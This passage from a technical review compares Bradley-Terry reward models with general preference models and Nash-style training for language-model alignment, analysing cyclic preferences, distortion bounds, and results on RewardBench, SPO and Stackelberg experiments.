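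The labels can differ widely from the population's preferences. If a random person labels each pair once in Xing's example at ε = 0.4, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.599², or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 35% of the time, C wins both 5% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The theorem therefore guarantees that A comes first in only 36% of such datasets.

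Collecting several labels per pair would help if developers combined them before training. Xiao and colleagues propose training on a single majority label for each pair. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. With five labellers per pair, A would win both its majority votes 46% of the time and B would win both of its votes 32% of the time. A's share would approach 100% as the number of labellers grew. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent systems already use majority labels. The guarantee does not hold for datasets that keep conflicting labels as separate examples, or for AI judges whose verdicts are averaged into a probability.

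More seriously, the theorem treats each prompt in isolation, whereas a reward model has to generalise across prompts. Suppose there are a thousand similar prompts, each with one response each of types A, B and C, and a single label per pair. About 599 of the labels will favour A over B, 599 will favour A over C, and 881 will favour B over C. If the network gives each type one score, its loss is the same as in Xing's example, and B comes first again. The dataset still contains the disagreement, even though labelling each pair once hides it within any one prompt.

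Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice. The small misfit in the Arena votes suggests a simpler explanation, that the average winner and the head-to-head winner are usually the same response. Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should always output the majority's favourite. They suggest that if three people in five prefer one answer, a fairer policy might give it 60% of the time, whereas an unpenalised Nash policy would give it every time.

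### Users who want different things

A response that wins most votes may not be the one that does people the most good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the difference. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses by the BT rule with their own utilities:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ(β·(u(y) − u(y'))).

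Here β sets how reliably users pick the response they value more, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The training data pool the answers of many users. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half the achievable average utility.

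Some loss is unavoidable when each user answers only one question. Suppose 19% of users value response S at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value S at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the two groups' votes cancel, and every comparison comes out at 50–50. S has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the pooled votes identifies S. If there are many responses, any method will almost always miss it. Taken to its limit, this construction shows that no method can guarantee a distortion below

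D = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The proof is short. The logistic curve lies between straight lines, so for any two responses

P(user prefers y to y') − 1/2 ≤ β·(L·u(y) − ℓ·u(y')),

where L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Because the right-hand side is linear, the inequality survives averaging over users and over responses. Now let the Nash policy play against the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero. It follows that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average utility, and L/ℓ equals D.

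For RLHF, the corresponding argument needs the average win rate as an intermediate step and uses the inequality twice. Without a KL penalty, this gives an upper bound of D². DPO has the same bounds in this analysis because it has the same optimum.

| How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | Nash learning: worst case | RLHF and DPO without a KL penalty: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
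| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The last column may overstate the problem, because Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for RLHF is strictly above D and grows at least in proportion to β, but not that it reaches D².

The Nash guarantee still holds when the KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, provided the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. RLHF's worst-case distortion, however, becomes at least exponential in β. The construction is a more extreme version of Xing's example. Nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response c, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each one beats c. A tiny minority loves b, which gives it slightly more wins against c than a gets, although a is worth more on average. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents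 training from changing that, so training can only choose between a and b, and it chooses b. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

These results depend heavily on the comparison data coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. Their analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that all users share the same β, and that their utilities are on a common scale and so can be added. The main bounds also assume unlimited data. Most importantly, the results describe the worst case over all possible populations. They show that RLHF lacks a guarantee that Nash learning has, but not how often real users would notice the difference.

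The Nash guarantee also covers only the average over everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a policy with this guarantee can still serve a subgroup badly, and propose a method that gives different groups different mixtures of responses. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring utility on held-out ratings. The worst-off group got about 78% of the utility of its best fixed mixture with Nash learning and 93% with their method (average distortions of 1.28 and 1.08). The improvement came from information about the user, which a general preference model doesn't provide by itself.

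### What inattentive raters miss

Votes also don't reflect quality differences that raters fail to notice. Xing models the log-odds of a comparison as the true difference in quality times the rater's attention, plus a bias. In the three-response example, the true qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters easily see why B is better than C, but pay a tenth as much attention to the difference between A and C. Under these assumptions, A is the best response and the Nash policy is right to choose it.

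The same votes have other possible explanations. B could be the best response, with raters favouring A over it only because A sounds more confident. Xing proves that if biases can differ from pair to pair, any votes are consistent with any true qualities. A general preference model can reproduce all three vote shares exactly, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Xing points out that Nash learning may estimate the observed preferences correctly, including cycles, without recovering the quality differences behind them.

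If two answers are equally fluent but one contains a subtle factual error, raters who miss the error will split evenly between them. A general preference model trained on their votes will predict 50%, which accurately describes the raters but doesn't help choose the correct answer.

Collecting more labels is at best an expensive solution. If raters pick the better answer 50.5% of the time, Xing's bound implies that any procedure needs at least 8,100 labels to identify that answer with 95% reliability, even without bias. Halving raters' attention quadruples that minimum, and with zero attention no number of labels is enough.

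Better measurements might help more. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. Some participants were six times as sensitive to it as others. Participants' choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some. However, judging bars is very different from judging chatbot answers, and slow responses can have other causes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, in theory and under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to identify the different types of voter in a population. Either kind of extra data could help both BT and general preference models.

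### What this predicts for training

In theory, general-preference methods have an advantage only on prompts where the response with the best average differs from the one that wins head to head, or where there is no head-to-head winner. If such prompts are as rare or as close to ties as the Arena votes suggest, the average gain from changing the preference model should be small. The gain should be larger on data with strong cycles or where users disagree sharply.

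Collecting new comparisons should shrink the gap further. When the compared responses are sampled from the current policy π, the BT ranking depends on each response's average win rate against π, P(y preferred to π), which also appears in the exponent of the Nash policy. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, a newly fitted reward model ranks A above B once C makes up less than about 26% of the samples. The first round of reward training with τ = 0.1 removes C almost entirely. If the developer then collects new votes and refits the scores, the next round will favour A without a general preference model. Drawing new samples but scoring them with the old reward model would not produce this change. When preferences are cyclic, repeated refitting could favour a different response each round, and a Nash method should retain an advantage.

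The choice of benchmark could hide or even reverse that advantage. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard compare each model with a fixed baseline, not with its strongest opponent. Suppose the baseline always answers with C. A policy that outputs B would score 88% and one that outputs A would score 60%, although A beats B in a direct comparison. A score against a fixed baseline is therefore weak evidence of whether a Nash method has found a better equilibrium. Comparing the two trained models with each other is a more direct test.

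## Scalar and general preference models on reward-model benchmarks

Reward-model benchmarks are the simplest place to compare BT reward models with general preference models. Researchers can train both from the same base model on the same data, so that they differ only in how they turn text into a preference.

### Models that read both responses at once

The most direct way to build a general preference model is to put the prompt and both responses into one input and train the network to predict which response people preferred. PairRM, from 2023, does this with a small classification layer on top of a language model, and PairPM, from 2024, takes the same approach. Because such a model processes the two responses together, it can predict cyclic preferences.

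Like the AI judges discussed earlier, such a model may also change its prediction when the responses are swapped. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models*, note that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions from both orders removes the inconsistency but doubles the computation.

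Pairwise comparison already takes a lot of compute. A BT reward model needs one pass through the network per response, so K responses take K passes. A pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2 passes to compare every pair, or K(K − 1) if it reads each pair in both orders. Five responses therefore take 10 or 20 passes instead of 5, and 32 responses take 496 or 992 instead of 32.

### Replacing the score with a vector

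GPM, the model that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs only K passes. The network reads one response at a time, as a BT reward model does, but outputs a short vector v(y) instead of a single score. A fixed matrix W then combines two vectors into a log-odds:

s(y, y') = v(y)ᵀ W v(y'), and P(y preferred to y') = σ(s(y, y')).

In the simplest case, each vector has two coordinates, and W has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For v(y) = (a, b) and v(y') = (a', b'), the formula becomes s(y, y') = ab' − ba'.

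This W is skew-symmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign), so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s. Since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), the two probabilities always add up to 1, and a response always ties with itself. GPM therefore doesn't need to average over both orders to remove an order effect.

Suppose the network gives three responses vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.50, 0.87) and C = (−0.50, −0.87). Then

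s(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.50) = 0.87

s(B, C) = (−0.50) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.50) = 0.87

s(C, A) = (−0.50) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next 70% of the time, a stronger cycle than any population of consistent people could produce.

The BT model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r(y), 1), so that s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). For longer vectors, W repeats the same two-by-two block along its diagonal, and each pair of coordinates adds its own term to the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n coordinates are enough to match any set of log-odds among n responses. The models they trained used between two and eight. They also scaled the vectors to length 1 and weighted each pair of coordinates according to the prompt, using a component they call a scale gate.

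### Adding a score back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that a two-coordinate GPM can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. For vectors of length 1, s(y, y') is the sine of the angle from v(y) to v(y'), so y beats y' only if v(y') lies within the half circle that runs anticlockwise from v(y). If one response beats all the others, their vectors must all lie in its half circle. Within that half circle, the response whose vector has the smaller angle always wins, so the responses form a ranking and can't form a cycle.

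With four coordinates, a cycle and a dominant response can coexist. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle rules out a dominant response. But their proof chooses the cycle's vectors in advance, and other vectors can produce the same scores while allowing a dominant response, as in their own four-coordinate construction. The better argument for their model is that it makes dominance easier to learn.

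They call it the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). It adds an ordinary score to GPM:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y').

With vectors of length 1 and the gate set to 1, the last term can't exceed 1 in size. A response that scores 2 points above its rivals therefore beats each of them at least 73% of the time, even if the rivals form a cycle. The network still needs only one pass per response.

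The formula resembles Xing's split of the Arena log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part, but training doesn't enforce that separation. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained HRC, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Averaged over opponents, the vector term for a response with vector (a, b) is then −0.51a − 0.13b. This is a scalar score between about −0.53 and 0.53, so the "cyclic" part of this model also partly scored responses the way a BT model does.

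### GPM's first results and a stronger baseline

RewardBench has 2,985 test items in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. A model's score is its average accuracy over the categories. Zhang and colleagues trained BT models and GPMs on about 80,000 comparisons from a dataset by the AI company Skywork. They used two base models, Gemma-2B-it (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion).

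On Gemma, the BT model scored 74.85 and the best GPM, with six coordinates, scored 82.29. On Llama, the BT model scored 90.56 and the best GPM, with eight coordinates, scored 91.90. Most of the gain on Gemma came from the two chat categories, which each rose by about 12 points in accuracy. Safety scores barely changed.

Two years later, Huang and colleagues trained the same kinds of model, using code built on Zhang and colleagues'. They used the same base models, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and a decontaminated Skywork dataset of the same size.

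| Base model | Preference model | RewardBench score, Zhang and colleagues | RewardBench score, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | BT | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, 2 coordinates | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM, 4 coordinates | 80.43 | 80.79 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, 2 coordinates plus score | – | 82.20 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC, 4 coordinates plus score | – | 81.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BT | 90.56 | 90.46 |
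| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, 2 coordinates | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM, 4 coordinates | 91.60 | 91.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, 2 coordinates plus score | – | 91.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC, 4 coordinates plus score | – | 91.99 |

GPM's scores on Gemma changed by less than a point between the two papers, but the BT score rose by almost five points, so GPM's advantage at these sizes fell from about 5.5 points to just over 1. Most of the original gain on Gemma therefore seems to come from a weak baseline.

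A difference in the recorded temperature settings could account for it. Huang and colleagues divided every model's scores by a temperature of 0.1 inside the loss, which makes the loss ten times as sensitive to a change in score. Zhang and colleagues list this temperature only for GPM. If they trained the small BT model without it, that model may have learned more slowly.

The smaller gain on Llama held up better, but it depends on design details. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 versions of GPM on Llama, varying the number of coordinates and whether they used the scale gate and the length-1 rule. Scores ranged from 90.18 to 91.90 and averaged 91.03, about half a point above the BT model. Three versions scored below the BT model. Comparing the best of 16 versions with a single BT run overstates the advantage of a typical GPM.

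### RewardBench 2 with the same training data

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench. A model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and most of the prompts are new. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The benchmark's six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and "ties", where several answers are equally valid and the model has to prefer all of them to the wrong ones.

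Huang and colleagues tested the same three kinds of model on this benchmark, which weights its six domains equally although they differ in size. The reported percentages are consistent with domains of 475, 160, 183, 450, 495 and 102 prompts, so one can calculate how many of the 1,865 prompts each model got right.

| Preference model | Llama-3.1-8B average | Llama-3.1-8B prompts correct | Gemma-2B average | Gemma-2B prompts correct |
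|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 70.10 | 1,422 | 55.93 | 1,166 |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 70.08 | 1,438 | 55.32 | 1,139 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 69.69 | 1,434 | 56.40 | 1,161 |
| HRC, 2 coordinates plus score | 70.95 | 1,454 | 57.63 | 1,199 |
| HRC, 4 coordinates plus score | 70.67 | 1,451 | 57.12 | 1,188 |

GPM shows no consistent advantage over BT. Its average is slightly lower in three of the four comparisons. When scores are weighted by number of prompts, GPM is ahead of BT on Llama and behind on Gemma. HRC beats BT in all four comparisons, with an average 0.6 to 1.7 points higher.

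HRC's best lead in average score on Llama, 0.85 points, could be due to chance. With domains this small, the standard error of one model's average is about 1.2 points. The error of the difference between two models is smaller because they get many of the same prompts right, but it is still about 0.9 points if they disagree on a tenth of the prompts. The count of correct prompts is stronger evidence for HRC. Its lead of 32 prompts would be about 2.3 standard errors if the models disagree on a tenth of the prompts, and 1.7 if they disagree on a fifth.

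That lead on Llama comes almost entirely from factuality (18 more correct) and focus (19 more), while HRC got 8 fewer mathematics prompts right. Huang and colleagues highlight the ties domain as evidence that HRC handles equally good answers better. In that domain, HRC leads BT by one prompt on Llama (76 against 75 out of 102) and by two on Gemma.

Scores also depend on chance during training, since a different random seed would give a somewhat different model, and the table has only one score for each configuration. The paper's ablations give a rough idea of how much scores can vary. Huang and colleagues removed either the gate, the limit on scores or the length-1 rule from each version of HRC, and three of the 12 reduced models scored higher than the full one. On Llama, removing the length-1 rule lowered the score by 0.97 points with two coordinates and raised it by 0.58 with four. It is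 hard to see why the rule would help one model and hurt the other, so some of this is probably noise. Liu and colleagues trained BT models on three similar subsets of data and found differences of up to 0.6 points, even after averaging over several benchmarks.

The ablations also offer some support for HRC. Of the eight full and reduced versions trained on each base model, all eight on Gemma and seven on Llama beat the BT model. The eight versions averaged 1.1 points above BT on Gemma and 0.6 points above it on Llama. But all eight are compared with the same BT run, so an unlucky run would inflate every comparison. A few more BT runs would be enough to check this.

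Even if HRC's gain is real, it probably doesn't come from representing cycles. Apart from the length-1 rule, a two-coordinate HRC is a special case of a four-coordinate GPM in which the extra coordinates are r(y) and 1. It can represent fewer preference patterns than that GPM, yet it scored higher on both base models. This suggests that the explicit score makes training easier.

### Why these benchmarks can't reward cycles

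Every RewardBench item has one agreed winner, so a model can get it right by scoring the better response 1 and the worse one 0. On RewardBench 2, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 are enough because the benchmark doesn't rank the three wrong answers. In the ties domain, all the valid answers can score 1. A scalar model can therefore get a perfect score on either benchmark, so the ability to represent cyclic preferences can't raise the highest achievable score.

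The benchmarks also miss BT errors that don't involve a cycle. In the earlier example of three 90% preferences, a BT model gets the percentages wrong but the order right, and accuracy depends only on the order.

Any gain for GPM or HRC on these tests must come from something else, such as easier optimisation, the prompt-dependent gate or the limits on their scores. Such a gain could be useful, but a BT model might get the same benefit from a better training recipe, as the repeated Gemma experiment suggests. GPM's clearest advantage is on data that researchers built to contain cycles.

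A fairer test would need several comparisons among the same responses, with enough votes on each pair to estimate how often one is preferred. It would then check how well each model predicts unseen votes. The Arena data allow this test for whole chatbots, and there a general preference model had almost no room to improve on a scalar one.

High scores on RewardBench don't guarantee good predictions of people's votes either. Liu and colleagues found that moving from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench often brought no improvement elsewhere. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2. But on PPE Preference, a set of about 16,000 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, it picked the response people preferred only 52.3% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

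### A BT model with better labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained them with the ordinary BT loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked comparisons under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models where these helped. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, looked for comparisons it got wrong, and retrieved similar ones from the unchecked pool. Language models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with examples of the human decisions in their prompts. This cycle ran eight times and produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically.

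On RewardBench 2, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1. Skywork's earlier model, with the same base and the same kind of loss, scored 71.8 after training on about 80,000 comparisons. Better and more data thus raised the score by about 12 points, while switching from BT to HRC on the same base model raised it by less than one. The two Skywork models also had different training settings, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

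In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Human-guided filtering helped much more than automatic filtering. After eight rounds of the first stage, average scores were about 72 with the original labels, 74 with automatic filtering only and 79 with human-guided filtering. Reversing the labels that the process flagged as wrong, and putting those comparisons back, raised the last score to 83.

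Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can be cyclic, but they expect most cycles to come from near-ties, subjective questions and annotators who disagree. They designed the process to find such cases. Annotators started with objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. In the second stage, the main filter kept a comparison if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with either a second reward model or the language-model judges.

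This kind of filter removes cycles because labels that all agree with one set of scores can't form a cycle. The process therefore selects data that fits the BT model, in addition to fitting the model to the data.

That helps only if the cycles are mistakes, and Liu and colleagues concede that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. Still, the filtering didn't make the model worse at predicting ordinary votes. The new Llama-based model scored 77.3 on PPE Preference, up from 62.2 for the earlier one. Liu and colleagues also removed training examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt, which lowers the risk that the model had already seen the answers.

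No published experiment separates the effect of removing cycles from the effect of correcting ordinary mistakes. The closest evidence is an informal observation in the appendix that reward models tended to pick up superficial cues, such as formatting, when the training data mixed comparisons with opposite preferences. Liu and colleagues call this under-studied. They also say the same data could train a model that represents cycles, which would be a more demanding test of GPM and HRC than another run on 80,000 comparisons.

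### Pairwise judges against scalar models

Larger pairwise models show the same dependence on the benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces results from the AI company DeepSeek, including those for 27-billion-parameter versions of a scalar BT model, a PairRM-type pairwise model and a generative reward model, which writes a critique before rating a response. The comparison also includes a language model prompted to judge pairs. Two further benchmarks are PPE Correctness, which uses questions with known answers, and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness on 49 kinds of everyday task.

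| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar BT model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Pairwise model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Prompted judge of pairs | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| Generative reward model | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

The pairwise model beats the scalar model by 5.4 points on RewardBench, but loses to it on both parts of PPE and roughly ties with it on RMB. RewardBench alone would therefore overstate the benefit of reading both responses together. On human votes, the scalar model has the best score of the four models.

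The paper's own proposal shows that a model can represent cycles without comparing vectors or reading two responses together. It gives each response a probability distribution over whole-number ratings, and the preference for one response over another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine combinations, an arrangement known as nontransitive dice. All three responses have an average rating of 5, so a single score per response would not capture the cycle.

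Stronger judges do better on some tasks. Liu and colleagues compared their Llama-based reward model with a judge that combined the verdicts of all the language models that had helped to label their data. The combined judge scored higher on PPE Correctness (89.6 to 83.4) and on JudgeBench (87.8 to 80.0), a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. The reward model scored higher on PPE Preference (77.3 to 75.7) and slightly higher on RewardBench 2 (84.1 to 83.2). The judges were models available in 2025, and newer ones may well have widened their lead.

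The combined judge's advantage is greatest on questions where answers are either right or wrong and a judge can work through the problem before deciding. A single score can represent preferences on these questions because the correct answer should beat every incorrect one. The difficulty is working out which answer is correct.

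## Training on preferences built to be cyclic

Reward-model benchmarks contain no cycles, so some researchers have constructed their own cyclic preferences. This makes the BT assumption false by design and often makes the Nash policy easy to work out.

### Using win rates as rewards

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested it on simulated robots and small choice problems, not on language models. In robot control, the policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A trajectory corresponds to a language model's response.

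At each step, SPO samples several trajectories from the current policy, and the preference source compares every pair. Each trajectory's reward is its average result against the others, on a scale from −1 (lost every comparison) to 1 (won every comparison). An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-reward trajectories more likely.

Suppose the samples are A, B, C and D, where A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and get a reward of 1/3, while D gets −1. Training therefore moves the policy away from D without favouring any member of the cycle. If the policy later drifts towards A, the option that beats A wins more often and its reward rises.

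SPO's reward estimates how often a trajectory beats the current policy, the same quantity that appears in the exponent of the KL-penalised Nash policy. SPO has no KL penalty, so it aims for the unpenalised Nash policy.

Earlier methods for finding a Nash policy often trained two policies against each other, which tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy is enough, because the game is symmetric and two players that start identical and follow the same update rule stay identical. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the last one.

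SPO compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 1,000 recent ones, so it needs only one new sample at a time. The queue doesn't work for language models, because comparing answers to different prompts is meaningless. SPO would need at least two responses to each prompt.

### SPO against a reward model

The baseline was a BT reward model trained on comparisons from the same simulated judge. Swamy and colleagues kept updating it with fresh data throughout training. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network sizes for the continuous-control tasks. SPO differed from the baseline both in having no single score per trajectory and in having no learned model between the judge and the policy.

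The simulated population had cyclic preferences among three options, A, B and C. Three groups made up shares a, b and c of the population. The first group preferred B to C, the second C to A, and the third A to B, and each was indifferent about the other pairs. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, the population prefers B to C 75% of the time, C to A 65% and A to B 60%. These three probabilities always add up to 2, the most that any mixture of consistent rankings allows. The Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c.

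SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million training steps, almost exactly matched the Nash probabilities for a range of group shares. The reward-model policy typically settled on one option. Swamy and colleagues had thought that updating the reward model often enough might fix this, since its scores would then follow the changing policy. But more frequent updates made training unstable, and less frequent ones made the policy settle early on an arbitrary option. Updating can correct a reward model when one response beats all the others, but it didn't work here, where the preferences were cyclic.

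The second test built a preference cycle in a continuous space, using a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The judge preferred one trajectory to another if its end point was up to 45 degrees further around a circle, and also rewarded distance from the centre up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, a Nash policy should spread its end points evenly around the circle. During training, SPO's robot repeatedly swept out full circles with a radius of about 10 in all ten runs. Swamy and colleagues show no reward-model result for this task.

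The robot's preferred direction keeps moving during training, so the even spread appears only across the whole run. The final version alone would go to roughly one point on the circle, which loses to a point slightly further round. Language-model developers usually release a single checkpoint, so a guarantee about the average policy is less useful to them than it sounds.

SPO still matched or beat the baseline when the preferences had no cycles and the judge preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. It used about 1 million comparisons, against 2.5 million for the reward model. SPO's ability to represent cycles can't explain this result. A more likely reason is that the baseline had to learn its reward model while the policy was training, whereas SPO used the judge's verdicts directly. The same advantage may explain part of SPO's success elsewhere.

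Swamy and colleagues then reversed each of the judge's verdicts with a fixed probability. SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many comparisons. SPO scored each trajectory by its win rate over 100 comparisons, which has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Human votes are also noisy, so this result favours learning some kind of model first. That could be a general preference model, which Swamy and colleagues didn't test.

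**Preferences about the whole trajectory.** In the last test, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter below a cap. SPO consistently learned to earn more early on and then limit its reward, while the policy trained with a reward model often failed to. That reward model scored each step from the current state and action, so the score couldn't depend on whether the step fell in the final quarter.

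That failure isn't evidence against the BT model itself, because one score per trajectory could rank these outcomes correctly by giving a low score to any trajectory that broke the cap. Reward models for language usually score the complete response, so they don't have this limitation.

### Cycles made from ratings of text

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a later version of the GPM paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates several responses to each prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on the quality chosen for that pair. They then labelled the winner of each pair according to its chosen quality, without telling the model which quality it was.

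This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, each using a different set of qualities. GPM, which represents responses as vectors, reached 100% accuracy on all four. The BT model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Both started from Gemma-2B-it.

Zhang and colleagues compare the BT model to random guessing, but the model's accuracy could not exceed 66.7%, because it ranks responses by a single score and a ranking can fit at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Three of the four BT results were close to that limit, and GPM's advantage came from not being subject to it.

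The perfect scores are weaker evidence of how well GPM would predict new cycles. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and tested on different comparison pairs from the same dataset, so memorisation could explain much of the result.

The cycles also depend on hiding from the model which criterion decided each comparison. UltraFeedback gives each response a single score per criterion, so the responses can't form a cycle on honesty alone or helpfulness alone. A BT model given the criterion along with the prompt could fit every label. If real cycles arise because people switch criteria between comparisons, asking them about one criterion at a time is an alternative to a general preference model.

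Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beat all three members of the cycle. Each prompt then had six comparisons, three within the cycle and three against the dominant response. This case motivated HRC, which adds an ordinary score to GPM's vectors.

Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to 75% and then towards 100%. A model that gets the three dominant comparisons right and performs at chance on the rest would plateau at 75%. HRC completed the first stage faster than a four-coordinate GPM and finished with higher accuracy. The two-coordinate GPM failed to learn the cycle.

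That failure is unsurprising, since two coordinates can't represent both the cycle and the dominant response. The model must get at least one of the six comparisons wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 83%. A BT model has the same limit, since it can rank the dominant response first and fit two of the three cyclic preferences. Four coordinates can represent both the cycle and the dominant response, so HRC's lead over the four-coordinate GPM supports the idea that an explicit score makes the pattern easier to learn. Huang and colleagues don't report final accuracies for each model, and they didn't include a BT baseline.

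### Reward, Nash and Stackelberg training

Neither text experiment trained a policy on the cyclic preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trained small language models on such preferences, comparing reward-based training, Nash training and its own proposed method.

The method replaces the Nash game with one in which the players take turns. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to produce a better one. The Leader is trained to give responses that are hard to beat. In practice, one model plays both roles and receives an instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower.

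If 40% of people rank three options A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B, the majority preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Leader always gives A, because A wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The Follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A.

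Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps a user who can ask for another answer. If the three groups are equally large, two independent draws from the Nash policy include the user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. When the Leader answers first and the Follower gives the later answers, the favourite appears within two answers 67% of the time and always within three, because the Follower moves to the next answer in the cycle each time.

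They trained a separate BT reward model for each of five qualities in the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, low complexity and low verbosity. The preference for response A over response B was the share of the five models that scored A at least as high as B. The models' combined votes can form cycles, like those of the pooled voters discussed earlier.

The resulting preferences were only mildly cyclic. Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 responses to each prompt and found at least one cycle on 57% of prompts. But about 77% of prompts had at most nine cycles of any length, so on those prompts fewer than 1% of the 1,140 possible triples of responses can have been cyclic.

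They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, using RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for reward-based training and Nash-MD-PG, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, for Nash training. The table shows how strongly the constructed preference function favoured one model's responses over another's.

| Comparison | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO over the starting model | 59.3% | 59.9% | 58.8% |
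| Nash over the starting model | 72.1% | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| Leader over the starting model | 73.4% | 70.7% | 68.1% |
| Follower over the starting model | 80.0% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
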